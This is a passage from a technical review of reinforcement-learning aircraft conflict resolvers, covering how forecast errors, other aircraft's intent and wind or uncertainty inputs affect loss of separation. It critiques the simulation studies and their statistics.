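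The right-hand column shows whether training with errors restores separation. The left-hand column shows how much that training worsens performance when the forecast is good, and should include extra distance flown as well as losses of separation. Running MVP in both columns would show how much harder the errors make the traffic for a resolver that does not learn.

A third policy would make the comparison much more informative. It would train without errors but with a required minimum separation of, say, 6.5 NM, then fly under the normal 5 NM rule. If it did as well as the error-trained policy, the benefit would come from extra separation alone, and a designer could get it by raising the minimum used in training. If the error-trained policy did better with the same extra distance flown, it must have learned when to add room or how to correct a failing plan. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge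 a similar gap in their own comparison, which includes no other robust method.

The errors should also resemble real ones. Wind should last for minutes and vary from place to place while aircraft hold their tracks, and each aircraft should keep its own speed error for the whole flight. Unannounced turns need a separate test because they are rare and large. A uniform wind with all aircraft holding their headings is a useful check on the simulator, since such a wind should hardly change the separation between aircraft. Each test should run once with decisions every few seconds and again with decisions every few minutes.

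Researchers can borrow much of the procedure from *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), which compares a learned controller with a conventional one under identical wind, sensor noise and random seeds, so that neither gets easier conditions. It also tests the unchanged learned controller in average winds of 13 to 15 metres per second, above the 3 to 12 used in training. A conflict resolver also needs testing beyond its training range, because the worst forecast error of the year may well be larger than any in the simulator.

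The right size for the training errors is an open question. In the margin model, the best policy stopped adding margin when errors were very large, so the experiment should train with errors of several sizes.

The order of training may also matter. Moec, Groot and Ellerbroek (2025), in *Mixed-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Conflict-Resolution*, trained policies first in a simple simulator and then in a realistic one. Compared with training only in the realistic simulator for the same total number of steps, this raised the reward by 24% and 37% for two algorithms that reuse stored experience. Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience gained little or got worse. These results are for reward rather than losses of separation, but proximal policy optimisation, which Brittain and colleagues and many others use, also learns only from fresh experience. Training without errors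 first and adding wind later might therefore give a worse result than training with wind throughout, and the experiment could try both.

If one policy loses separation in 1% of encounters and the other in 0.5%, the test needs about 4,700 independent encounters per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates ten times lower, it needs about 47,000. Each policy also needs several training runs, because two runs of the same program can produce policies of different quality. This is a lot of simulation, but it should be feasible, since Brittain and colleagues finished their training run within hours.

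## Experiments that supply or withhold the other aircraft's intent

Researchers at Delft have measured how much rule-based resolvers gain from knowing another aircraft's intent (its planned manoeuvres). There is much less evidence about learned resolvers, partly because most train among aircraft that never turn.

### False alarms and missed conflicts

State-based prediction extends an aircraft's current track in a straight line, so it makes two kinds of error when routes include turns. If an intruder is heading for the ownship's path but will turn away at a waypoint before reaching it, the prediction gives a false alarm. If the intruder is flying clear of the ownship but will turn towards it at the next waypoint, the prediction misses the conflict until the turn begins.

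A resolver given the intruder's waypoints can avoid the false alarms and detect the otherwise missed conflicts in advance. In the right-angle crossing worked out earlier, five minutes' notice of the intruder's 30-degree turn would reduce the ownship's right turn to 3 degrees, from the 9 degrees needed when it reacts late.

But the intruder may not follow its plan. If it flew straight on, the ownship's 3-degree turn would have reduced the miss distance from 6 NM to 3.8 NM, and doing nothing would have been safer. To keep 5 NM whether or not the intruder turns, the ownship would need to turn about 9 degrees left at the start, so that the intruder passes ahead in both cases. That turn is as sharp as the late reaction, and the ownship would have to hold it for much longer.

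### Delivery drones that turn five times

*The Effect of Intent on Conflict Detection and Resolution* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2020) tested these alternatives on delivery drones in BlueSky. The drones all flew at the same height, without wind, and had to stay at least 200 metres apart. Each flew 15 to 20 NM and changed heading five times. Each traffic level, with 86, 112 or 148 drones in the air at once, was simulated three times with different routes.

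The drones used a five-minute lookahead. Their resolver, the Solution Space Diagram, rules out every velocity that would lead to a loss of separation with any neighbour and picks one of the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues tried picking the safe velocity that needed the smallest change from the current one, and picking the safe velocity closest to the drone's heading to its destination. An intruder's planned turns change which velocities the diagram rules out.

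| Information used | What the resolver avoids | Losses of separation compared with state only |
|---|---|---|
| State only | The intruder's straight-line path | – |
| State and intent together | Both the straight-line path and the announced route | Fewer, mostly when drones make the smallest change |
| State or intent | The announced route, or the straight-line path once drones start avoiding each other | More |

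Using both state and intent information produced the most conflict alerts but fewer losses of separation than using state alone. This benefit disappeared at the highest traffic density if drones picked the velocity closest to their destination heading. The information used did not seem to affect how severe the losses were. Ribeiro and colleagues show the loss counts only in charts, without exact totals.

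The poor result for "state or intent" surprised Ribeiro and colleagues, because in principle it should give the most accurate prediction. It uses the announced route while everyone is flying normally and switches to a straight-line projection when drones start to manoeuvre. The problem arises when an intruder starts avoiding another aircraft just before a planned turn. The intruder may then skip the turn and stay close to its current velocity, and a resolver that has been relying on the turn detects this too late. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that a resolver must keep state-based prediction running at all times.

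Protecting against both possibilities leaves fewer safe velocities to choose from, however. With the smallest-change rule, the share of velocities that were free of conflict fell from 41% at the lowest density to 23% at the highest, and the share of calculations that found no safe velocity rose from 4.6% to 12.7%. When the "state and intent" version found no safe velocity, it dropped the intent and tried again with only the straight-line paths.

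### Why state-based prediction found only 10% of conflicts

On average, state-based prediction detected only about 10% of the conflicts that existed at any moment. Hardly any of its alerts were false alarms, which Ribeiro and colleagues attribute to the short look-ahead time.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 90% of conflicts that it missed. If the look-ahead were too short for turns to cause false alarms, it would also be too short for turns to hide conflicts. The drones' legs average about 3.5 NM, or six minutes at their top speed of around 35 knots, so most drones will turn within the five-minute look-ahead. In random traffic, the straight-line paths should also cross about as often as the real routes do, so false alarms should be roughly as common as missed conflicts.

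A more likely reason is that the drones were resolving conflicts while Ribeiro and colleagues counted them. A drone steers out of a conflict soon after state-based prediction finds it, so few such conflicts, true or false, exist at any moment. Conflicts that state-based prediction misses because they come after a turn stay in the count until the turn. If this is the reason, the 10% greatly understates how many conflicts a state-based resolver eventually finds. Ribeiro and colleagues' results support this, because intent changed the number of losses much less than the number of detected conflicts. State-based prediction still caught many of the conflicts, but later.

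For a learned resolver that decides every few seconds, the 10% figure therefore matters less than the number of conflicts still unsolved after the turn. That number depends on how quickly the aircraft can reach the required separation.

### Airliners that broadcast their waypoints

Van Baardwijk's master's thesis, *iFly in BlueSky* (2026), compares MVP with Autonomous Aircraft Advanced (A3), which a European project designed for airliners that separate themselves without a controller. Under A3, each aircraft broadcasts where and when it will turn. When two plans conflict, the aircraft with lower priority adds two waypoints to go around the other, then broadcasts its new plan.

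The simulated traffic consisted of Boeing 747s at one level, with densities of 35, 40 and 45 aircraft per 10,000 square NM. There were far fewer aircraft than in the drone experiment, but the sky was much more crowded relative to the separation they need. At the highest density, circles with a 5 NM radius around every airliner would add up to 35% of the area, compared with about 2.4% for the 200-metre circles around Ribeiro and colleagues' drones.

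A3 had substantially fewer conflicts and losses of separation than MVP at all three densities. MVP also caused many more secondary conflicts, in which avoiding one aircraft leads to a conflict with another. But when separation was lost, aircraft came closer together with A3. At the highest density, pairs of aircraft came within 3.3 NM, two-thirds of the required separation, more than three times an hour with A3 and never with MVP.

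Van Baardwijk compares this with a published estimate for British controlled airspace of one such event per 10,000 aircraft. If about 1,000 aircraft cross the simulated area each hour, that estimate implies 0.1 events an hour, so A3's rate was at least 30 times higher. The real gap is probably a little wider, because 450 aircraft that each take 40 minutes to cross amount to closer to 700 an hour.

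### How much of A3's advantage comes from intent

The simulated airliners fly straight from their entry point to their destination, so their original plans contain no turns. Until an aircraft manoeuvres to avoid another, its broadcast plan and its straight-line path are the same. The false alarms and missed conflicts that Ribeiro and colleagues studied can therefore arise only from avoiding manoeuvres and the turns back to the route. Intent could still help here, because MVP does not know when a neighbour will turn back. But A3 and MVP differ in much else:

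| | A3 | MVP |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Who manoeuvres | The lower-priority aircraft, or both if the conflict is under 3 minutes away | Both |
| Manoeuvres | Turns of up to 60 degrees | Turns and speed changes, without a limit |
| Response time | A simulated pilot delay, averaging 30 seconds, or 5.7 seconds for urgent conflicts | None |

The longer look-ahead time alone could explain many of the prevented conflicts. In a simulation with straight routes and no wind, MVP could also have used a 10-minute look-ahead without losing accuracy, except for aircraft already manoeuvring.

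Traffic density also differed between the two methods. MVP often slowed aircraft down, so they stayed in the measured area longer and the density rose above its target. A3 pushed some aircraft out of the area, where the simulation did not record their conflicts. The number of aircraft pairs grows with the square of the density, so if, hypothetically, MVP's traffic were 10% above the target and A3's 10% below, MVP would have about 1.5 times as many conflicts for this reason alone. The crowding is a real drawback of slowing aircraft down, but the unrecorded conflicts outside the area make A3 look better than it is.

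Van Baardwijk acknowledges most of these differences and ran each scenario only once per method. The thesis therefore shows that a complete system with shared plans can prevent many more losses than MVP, but not how much of the reduction is due to the plans.

### Why A3's failures went deeper

Part of the difference in depth is a selection effect. MVP aims for exactly 5 NM of separation, so many of its losses are slight, while A3 prevents most of the easy conflicts, leaving the difficult ones. This can explain why A3's losses were deeper on average, but not why it had more deep losses in total.

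Outdated broadcasts are a possible cause. A3 checks a new route against the latest broadcasts, but the aircraft broadcasts its own new route only after the pilot approves it, which takes 30 seconds on average. In that time, an aircraft at 475 knots flies 4 NM, and a neighbour may also be waiting for its pilot to approve a new route. Each could then choose a route that is safe only if the other keeps to its old one.

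The original design had a state-based check for urgent conflicts, which should catch some of these cases. Van Baardwijk's version detects conflicts from intent only. It also delays every urgent manoeuvre by 10 seconds, a delay the original applies only after a state-based alert. This mistake raised the average response time from 5.7 to 15.7 seconds, during which an aircraft flies about 2 NM.

Some of the deep losses may be unrelated to intent. When A3 finds no safe turn within 60 degrees, it takes the turn that loses the least separation, while MVP can turn further or slow down. Van Baardwijk suspects that differences from the original A3 program caused the deep losses, because an earlier safety evaluation of A3 by Blom and Bakker, with random wind and aircraft performance, did not find them so often. Restoring the state-based check and removing the 10-second delay separately would show which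 matters. Ribeiro and colleagues' results make the missing state-based check a strong candidate.

### When knowing the streets is enough

A resolver may not need to know a plan if there are only a few things the other aircraft can do. Badea, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *The Benefits of Using Intent Information in Tactical Conflict Resolution*, simulated drones that have to fly above city streets, with several levels of traffic and wind. They compared three resolvers:

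- One knows only the positions and velocities of other drones.
- One also knows the street map. It works out every junction that an intruder could reach and prepares for a conflict at each of them, as a defensive driver would.
- One knows the street map and the route that each intruder has announced.

Knowing the street map made the drones much safer with little loss of efficiency. Knowing the other aircraft's intent was not critical to this improvement. Both map-based resolvers also kept any conflict that only state-based prediction found, as Ribeiro and colleagues advise.

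The state-only drones slowed down to let others pass, while the drones in the other two versions could stop short of a junction. Some of the gain from the map therefore probably comes from being able to stop. The comparison between the map and intent versions is cleaner because both used the same rules for giving way.

This result is unlikely to hold for airliners. A drone above a street can turn only at junctions, and waiting there delays it by a few seconds. An airliner can turn at any moment by any angle and cannot stop, so preparing for everything it might do would require very large margins.

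Wind can also make announced plans wrong, even when every pilot is trying to follow them. Badea, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient conflict detection and resolution for high-uncertainty constrained urban airspace operations*, describe their earlier simulations in which every drone had a required time at each waypoint. These plans prevented conflicts in good conditions. But wind and late departures made the drones miss their times, and the manoeuvres they then needed to avoid each other put them even further off their plans.

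Newer planners still assume that intent is known. *Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) presents a program that plans an emergency landing around the known plans of nearby aircraft and generates instructions for some of them to move. It found workable instructions for all 575 conflicts in its test. The program adds a buffer for position errors, but no practical buffer could cover an unannounced turn for long. After a 30-degree turn at 250 knots, an aircraft gets about 2 NM further from its planned position every minute.

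### What learned resolvers know about other aircraft's plans

Most learned resolvers do not receive the other aircraft's plans. The network in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* receives the position, speed and heading of the closest intruders, but only its own aircraft's destination, which is included to help it fly more efficiently. The delivery drones of Sharifi and colleagues broadcast basic data such as position and speed. The route code in Brittain and colleagues' sector is a partial exception.

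Leaving out the other aircraft's plans does no harm in training if those aircraft never turn. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) assumes a single intruder that neither changes its intent nor reacts to the learning aircraft. In the test with "stochastic" intruders in *Obstacle Avoidance for UAS in Continuous Action Space Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the intruders' starting positions and headings vary between episodes, but their headings stay fixed within each episode.

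If the intruders in a simulator never turn, a network can learn to rely completely on straight-line prediction. It can't learn to recognize signs of a turn, because there are none. Adding the intruder's waypoints to the input would not help either, since they would give the same information as the heading.

The same assumption is common outside machine learning. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) describes predicting an intruder's path at constant velocity as common practice, and as a rough model of an intruder that is unaware of the drone. The prediction is updated with each new sensor reading and treated as valid only for a limited time. This is enough for a fixed rule to react to a turn once the turn has started. But the turn may put a learned policy in a situation unlike any in its training, for example because the intruder is already very close when it first becomes a threat.

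### Training against pilots who change their minds

*Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft*, the Dresden study mentioned earlier, trains its drone against pilots who behave partly at random. The network receives data such as the two aircraft's positions and headings, the distance between them, risk warnings and recent avoidance manoeuvres. The abstract does not list flight plans among the inputs, so the drone has to react to what it observes.

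During training, the reward heavily penalises losing separation and spending time in a risk zone, but the abstract doesn't give the rate at which separation was lost. The strength of the evidence from its collision-free flights depends on the number of encounters. With no collisions in 100 encounters, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%, while with none in 10,000 it could be up to about 0.03%.

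The missing baseline matters because a highly agile drone might avoid most collisions even if trained only against aircraft that fly straight. At a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it moves 250 metres in 10 seconds, which is more than enough to miss a light aircraft. An airliner in a 25-degree bank has almost the same sideways acceleration, but it needs 5 NM of separation.

*Intent-Aware Collision Avoidance for UAVs in High-Density Non-Cooperative Environments* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a learned resolver with and without intent. In the study, a drone flies among birds and stray aircraft that share no information. A prediction module estimates where each is going in the short and long term, and the policy receives these estimates along with the current situation.

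In 1,000 test flights, the drone completed its mission 15.2 percentage points more often than one trained with the same basic algorithm alone. If each method flew 1,000 times, a gap above 5 points would rarely occur by chance, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But Liu and colleagues also designed a new control module and a special reward, and the abstract does not separate the effects of these additions from the effect of the predicted intent.

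With 120 obstacles per square kilometre, 88.1% of missions succeeded. The obstacles were on average about 90 metres apart, which is far more crowded than any airspace for crewed aircraft. The result suggests that guessing intent from motion can help, but it measures mission completion among obstacles, not whether aircraft kept a required separation.

Fremond and colleagues' most resilient policy also lacked reliable plans when intent changed in flight, and they did not compare it with a version that received reliable plans.

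### Climbs and level-offs

No one seems to have published an experiment that trained the same en route resolver with and without other aircraft's plans, or that tested one against unannounced climbs and level-offs. Ribeiro et al. and van Baardwijk each kept all aircraft at a single altitude.

Intent probably matters most in the vertical direction. Suppose an intruder climbs at 2,000 feet per minute and will level off 1,000 feet below the ownship, the normal vertical separation. When it is 4,000 feet below, straight-line prediction shows it losing vertical separation in 90 seconds and reaching the ownship's level in two minutes. If their tracks cross at about that time, the predicted conflict is a false alarm, and this would happen in many routine climbs. A resolver that knows the intruder's cleared level can ignore it.

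But if the intruder misses its level, vertical separation is lost at once, and 30 seconds later the intruder is at the ownship's height. A policy trained only with aircraft that level off as planned would probably learn to ignore a climbing intruder until then. A policy that is not given the cleared level would react to the climb, but it would also make many unnecessary avoidance maneuvers a day.

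A policy given both the plan and the current state may not use both. Ribeiro and colleagues' resolver had a rule that made it avoid the straight-line path as well as the announced route. A learned policy has no such rule, and if aircraft always follow their plans in training, it can learn to ignore the vertical speed. The simulator would therefore have to include aircraft that miss a turn or climb through their planned level. These events may be too rare in real traffic for the policy to learn from, so they would have to occur more often in training. The policy would then expect too many deviations from plans and keep more distance than it needs, unless these episodes were given correspondingly less weight in training.

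## Experiments that build wind or probability into the policy's inputs

A resolver can also receive a measure of how wrong its predictions might be. In the margin model, a policy given the size of the day's error deviated less on average and lost separation less often. Experiments with single drones flying in wind show a similar benefit. The benefit has not been measured for conflict resolvers, because the researchers who supplied such information did not report results without it.

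### Position error inside the conflict test

Researchers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics trained two resolvers that allow for position error when deciding whether aircraft are in conflict. *Tactical Conflict Solver Assisting Air Traffic Controllers Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sui, Ma and Wei, 2023) covers conflicts between two aircraft, and *Priority-based intelligent resolution method of multi-aircraft flight conflicts* (Sui, Zhou and Cui, 2024) extends the method to conflicts among several. Both resolvers use ACKTR, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy's choices.

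Both papers use the same error model, in which an aircraft's true position follows a normal distribution around its predicted position. As in Paielli and Erzberger's calculation, the spread across the track is constant and the spread along it grows steadily with time. The program calculates an ellipse that should contain the true position with a set probability (90% in the 2023 paper) and draws a circle around that ellipse. Two aircraft are in conflict if their circles come within 10 km (5.4 NM) of each other while the aircraft are less than 300 metres apart in height.

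The circle's radius never exceeds 1 NM, so the error adds at most 2 NM to the required distance between predicted positions. Neither paper describes moving the aircraft by a random amount, so the simulated aircraft apparently fly as predicted. The resolver learns to keep them further apart, much as it would if the designers had raised the required minimum. Pham and colleagues instead shift the detour by a random error and reward the network based on the outcome.

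The 1 NM cap is hard to justify. Sui, Ma and Wei take it from RNAV 1, a navigation standard, because they argue that aircraft correct their own course. But an aircraft that stays on course can still arrive early or late. If the spread along the track grew by 0.25 NM per minute, Paielli and Erzberger's typical figure, the radius of the 90% circle would exceed 1 NM within two minutes and reach 3.2 NM by six minutes, when the predicted conflict would occur. The cap therefore removes most of the speed and wind error that the model should represent.

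The size of the ellipse is also an input to the policy. For each of up to 30 aircraft, the network receives eight numbers: longitude, latitude, altitude, climb rate, speed, heading, aircraft type and the length of the ellipse's long axis. It receives them for the present and for predictions 3, 6, 9 and 12 minutes ahead. However, the formula has a single growth rate for all aircraft, so the ellipse depends only on how far ahead the prediction is, which the network can already work out from the position of the numbers in its input. The ellipse's size therefore cannot help the network be more careful around one aircraft than another, or on one day than another.

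### What the 94% and 85% success rates measure

Sui, Zhou and Cui generated 7,000 conflict scenarios from one day's flight plans around a busy Chinese waypoint. They trained the policy on 6,000 and tested it on the other 1,000. With 20 to 30 aircraft in the airspace, the success rate was 94% on the training scenarios and 85% on the test scenarios. Both sets used the same error model, so the gap measures how well the policy copes with unfamiliar traffic rather than with errors.

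Part of the success comes from a ranking rule outside the network. The program starts with the aircraft that has the most conflicts or the least time left. If the instruction fails a trajectory check, the program withdraws it and moves that aircraft to the back of the queue. This order worked significantly better than a random one.

Sui, Ma and Wei report that their earlier resolver solved 87.1% of 1,000 test conflicts, and 81.2% when traffic was 1.4 times as dense. Random instructions solved 46% and 39%. These random rates are high partly because a climb or descent often works whichever aircraft makes it. The 87.1% counts the better of two attempts at each conflict, one for each choice of which aircraft to instruct first.

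Both papers compare ACKTR with other learning algorithms, but neither reports a version without the circles or without the ellipse input, so we don't know whether either one helped.

These experiments are also a weak test of horizontal error because both policies mostly change altitude. In the 2023 experiment, a single instruction was enough in 94% of the solved conflicts. Once two aircraft are 300 metres apart in height, a mile of horizontal error no longer matters. A slow climb would matter a great deal, but the error model doesn't include vertical error.

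In these tests, an unresolved conflict is one the software passes to the controller because its instruction failed the software's own check, not a loss of separation. But the check uses the same capped circles, so it can approve an instruction that would fail under a realistic speed error.

### Voting over disturbed inputs

Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, handle uncertainty at the moment of decision. They start from the speed-advisory network of Brittain and colleagues and add a module that runs it many times on slightly different inputs. Every 12 seconds, the module does the following for each aircraft:

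1. It scales every input number to lie between 0 and 1 and makes five copies of the whole input.
2. It adds a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to each number in each copy, and cuts off any result below 0 or above 1.
3. It runs each copy through the network five times, switching off a random 20% of the units in two layers each time. This is called Monte Carlo dropout.
4. For each copy, it counts how often the five runs chose each action and draws one action with those probabilities.
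5. The aircraft takes the action that is most common among the five copies.

The random amounts represent errors in the reported traffic, which Guo and colleagues call state uncertainty. Dropout represents model uncertainty, the gaps in what the network learned from limited training. If the outputs differ between runs with different units missing, the network was probably trained on few similar situations.

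Guo and colleagues trained the network on one simple sector layout and tested it on three others, B, C and D, without further training. The table gives the number of aircraft, out of 30, that crossed without coming within 3 NM of another, averaged over 50 simulations.

| Layout | Network alone | Disturbed inputs only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
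| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

Every version of the module improved on the network alone. In layout B, disturbing the inputs cut the number of aircraft that lost separation from 5.4 to 1.4 per simulation. Using both parts together was never best, and in layouts C and D it did slightly worse than either part alone.

These results don't measure performance under state uncertainty, although the module is partly meant to handle it. The paper describes no noise in the simulator's position reports, so the only noise is what the module adds. The layout is the unfamiliar part of the test. The module's gains at different traffic densities fit this interpretation. When aircraft entered layout C more closely spaced than in training, the full module raised the average from 18.80 to 29.20 aircraft. With widely spaced traffic in layout B, the gain was only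 0.43 aircraft.

The added noise is also large. The paper doesn't give the scale for each input, but a distance scaled over 100 NM would get up to 10 NM of noise, far more than any radar error. The vote probably helps by smoothing out erratic choices in situations the network has not learned well.

Part of the gain might come from choosing actions less randomly. If the baseline sampled its actions in these tests, as it does in training, it would take an action it gives a 70% probability only 70% of the time. A vote among five independent samples would choose that action at least 84% of the time. Comparing against a baseline that always takes the most probable action would show how much of the gain this explains.

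Voting also can't add a margin that the network never learned. If all 25 runs give "hold speed", the aircraft holds its speed, whether the wind forecast is good or poor. The vote split might be more useful as a warning to a controller, but Guo and colleagues use it only to choose the action.

### Wind as an input to a single drone

*Evaluating reinforcement learning-based neural controllers for quadcopter navigation in windy conditions* gives the clearest comparison between training a policy in wind and giving it wind as an input. Andres, Martinez and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly through waypoints, passing within half a metre of each. The policy sets the drone's velocity ten times a second. Some versions also receive the wind's strength and direction relative to the drone.

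They tested every version on four course shapes in calm air and in a 10 metres per second (19-knot) wind that kept changing direction. The table gives the share of courses completed and the average number of steps, where fewer steps mean a faster flight.

| Wind in training | Wind as an input | Calm air | Windy air |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100%, 65.9 steps | 82%, 130.7 steps |
| Always 10 m/s | No | 96%, 92.6 steps | 97%, 85.3 steps |
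| Always 10 m/s | Yes | 100%, 81.1 steps | 98%, 98.2 steps |
| Varying, 0 to 10 m/s | No | 96%, 81.4 steps | 78%, 122.5 steps |
| Varying, 0 to 10 m/s | Yes | 100%, 70.1 steps | 98%, 92.1 steps |

Training in a constant 10 metres per second wind helped in windy air but made flights in calm air take 41% more steps. When the wind varied during training and the policy received it as an input, the increase in calm air fell to 6%, and the drone still completed 98% of the windy courses.

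The two rows with varying wind are the most informative. Without wind as an input, the policy trained in varying wind did no better in windy air than one trained without wind, presumably because, as in the margin model, it had to use one compromise for both good and bad days. Adding the input raised success in windy air from 78% to 98%.

These figures are somewhat inflated for every version, because Andres and colleagues report the best result from about 20 checkpoints during each training run. With only three training runs per version, a gap of 20 percentage points is probably real, but the difference between 97% and 98% is not meaningful.

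The best policy overall was trained without wind and did not receive wind as an input. It had to pass within 0.1 metres of each waypoint during training, but only within 0.5 metres in the test. It completed every course, taking 57.8 steps in calm air and 83.5 in windy air. The tighter training tolerance is similar to training a resolver with a larger required minimum separation. But flying more precisely made the drone faster, whereas keeping more distance makes an airliner fly further, so a resolver is unlikely to get the same benefit without longer routes.

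Andres and colleagues also gave one policy its last four observations, from which it could in principle infer the wind. Its success rate in wind was only 66%. However, they apparently trained it in calm air, where past observations contain no information about wind, so this result is weak evidence about whether memory could replace a wind input.

### How much of the gain comes from perceiving the wind

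In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, Al Tasim and Sun try to measure the value of wind information directly. Their drone has no wind sensor, so a separate network estimates the wind from six seconds of the drone's motion and motor commands. This is possible because a drone has to lean into the wind to stay on course. Averaged over a level flight, the estimate is typically wrong by 0.4 metres per second.

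A learned policy receives this estimate and adds corrections to a conventional controller. Al Tasim and Sun flew three versions through 225 identical sets of wind and sensor noise:

- The conventional controller alone strayed from its path by 1.32 metres on average.
- The learned policy with its wind inputs set to zero strayed by 0.99 metres.
- The learned policy with the wind estimate strayed by 0.68 metres.

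The wind estimate therefore accounts for 48% of the total improvement. Its share was 38% in winds of 4 metres per second, 66% at 8, and 38% at 12. In separate climbing flights, the estimate made horizontal tracking slightly worse at 3 metres per second, where wind has little effect and the estimate mostly adds noise.

This comparison could easily overstate the benefit, although Al Tasim and Sun call it conservative because both learned versions use the same trained network. That network always had the wind estimate during training, so it learned to rely on it, and the zeros wrongly indicate calm air. A policy trained without the estimate could learn to infer the wind from its own tilt and tracking error. It might do much better than the policy with zeroed inputs, which would shrink the 48%.

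### How far the drone results carry over

Neither drone experiment involves a second aircraft, so they support the general idea of including the conditions in a policy's inputs but do not show that doing so improves separation. A drone corrects its velocity within a fraction of a second using the current wind at its own position, while a resolver must account for how the wind will change the distance between two aircraft several minutes from now.

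The same wind can remove several miles of separation or none, depending on whether the aircraft hold their tracks or their headings, so the wind vector alone would not be enough as an input. The wind's effect on the predicted miss distance would be more useful. The network would benefit most from information about how the wind will affect an aircraft after it turns or changes level, because the reported ground speeds don't yet include that effect.

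The accuracy of the wind input also differs between experiments. Andres and colleagues give the policy the simulator's own wind, while Al Tasim and Sun's estimate is off by 0.4 metres per second. Portillo Perez and colleagues put the typical error of a six-hour wind forecast at 6 metres per second. A resolver trained on exact winds could learn to rely too heavily on its wind input, so the training input should include forecast errors of realistic size.

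### From an ensemble forecast to a conflict probability

To account for uncertainty in the weather forecast, a resolver could take as input a conflict probability computed from an ensemble of forecasts. The simplest method is to simulate both flights under each forecast and count how often the aircraft come within 5 NM of each other. If this happens in 30 of 300 forecasts, the conflict probability is 10%.

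Counting works poorly for rare events. The count of 2 in 300 that de la Mota and colleagues obtained for one pair of aircraft would, if the forecasts were independent, be compatible with a true probability anywhere between about 0.1% and 2.4%. Their own method uses the distances in all the forecasts:

1. It describes the 300 wind fields as an average wind plus a few patterns of variation, each with a random weight. Four patterns covered 69% of the variation on the morning in question.
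2. It calculates the aircraft's trajectories for 16 combinations of the weights.
3. It fits a polynomial that gives the trajectories for any other combination, so that the program doesn't have to calculate each one from scratch.
4. It uses the polynomial to estimate a smooth probability distribution for the distance between the aircraft, and takes the part below 5 NM.

The 2.6% probability that this method gave for the same pair depended on the number of patterns. It was 1.5% with three patterns, 2.7% with five and 2.8% with eight. The probability also changes as new positions arrive. It rose from 2.6% to 5.0% if the aircraft were known to be less than 25 NM apart about two minutes before their closest approach.

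These probabilities are less suitable for a resolver that acts a few minutes ahead because they combine older and newer forecasts. De la Mota and colleagues collected 300 forecasts by pooling, with equal weight, six issues of a 50-member ensemble made between 6 and 66 hours in advance. Older forecasts usually disagree more, so the pooled spread probably overstates the uncertainty in the latest issue. Using only the latest issue would solve this, but counting 50 forecasts can only give probabilities in steps of 2%.

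Computing time is also a problem. The calculation with four patterns took more than five minutes on a laptop for one scenario, and a learning resolver would need new probabilities at every decision over thousands of episodes. Portillo Perez and colleagues' formula for the spread of the miss distance is much faster to compute, and the ensemble could supply the spread of the wind error for each day.

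In the right-angle crossing with a planned miss distance of 6 NM and 8 minutes to go, if the wind error had a standard deviation of 3 metres per second along the most harmful direction, the miss distance would have a standard deviation of 0.78 NM and the chance of coming within 5 NM would be 10%. With a wind error of 6 metres per second, that chance would be 26%. The positions, speeds and headings are identical in both cases, so a policy that receives only those inputs has to treat both cases the same.

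*Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026) describes another way to obtain the spread, for a system that predicts whether a flight will meet dangerous weather. The system uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical method, to estimate the wind between scattered measurements and the uncertainty of each estimate, which grows with distance from the measurements. It adds this uncertainty to that of the predicted trajectory at each step. This would give a resolver a different uncertainty for each aircraft, which the ellipses in the Nanjing experiments don't provide.

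### Resolvers that receive a probability

No one seems to have published a learned resolver that takes a conflict probability or a forecast variance as an input, although the literature is scattered and one may exist. The closest are Pham and colleagues' network, which receives the size of the simulated execution error, and the two Nanjing resolvers, which receive an ellipse. In all three, this input is a simulator setting rather than an estimate of the uncertainty on a particular day.

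*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) chooses manoeuvres with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates its output by gradually removing random noise. The policy is probabilistic, but its inputs are the states of its own aircraft and the nearest others, and the relative position of the next waypoint. The abstract of *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* reports safe separation under various sources of uncertainty, but mentions no input for the size of the uncertainty.

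A conflict probability alone may be a poor input for such a resolver. In the crossing above, the probability is 26% for a planned miss distance of 6 NM with a spread of 1.56 NM, and also for 5.5 NM with a spread of 0.78 NM. To reduce the probability to 1%, the resolver would have to add 2.6 NM to the planned miss distance in the first case but only 1.3 NM in the second. Supplying the predicted miss distance and its spread separately would let the network tell these cases apart.

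The comparison should include a policy trained from the start without the uncertainty input, not just one with the input set to zero after training. Testing the informed policy with the spread from a different day is also useful. If its manoeuvres stay the same, the network has learned to ignore the input, and any advantage over the uninformed policy must come from something else.

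## Evidence from real traffic data, controllers' assessments and a flight trial

In most experiments on learned resolvers, the researchers chose how large the prediction errors would be. Records of real flights show how large they are in practice. Controllers can judge whether a resolver's instructions would still work despite such errors, and a flight trial tests a resolver with real aircraft in real weather. All three kinds of evidence exist, but no one seems to have used them to measure how well a learned resolver keeps aircraft apart when a prediction is wrong.

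### A simulator built from London's traffic

Pepper and colleagues built a digital twin of the en route airspace controlled from London, a simulator that reproduces the real airspace from its own data. NATS, which controls this airspace, supplied radar tracks, flight plans, controllers' instructions and weather data for more than 20 million flights since 2016. The user picks one or more sectors to simulate. Aircraft outside those sectors follow their recorded flights. When an aircraft enters a simulated sector, the twin starts to generate its motion, and a person or an AI agent takes control of it.

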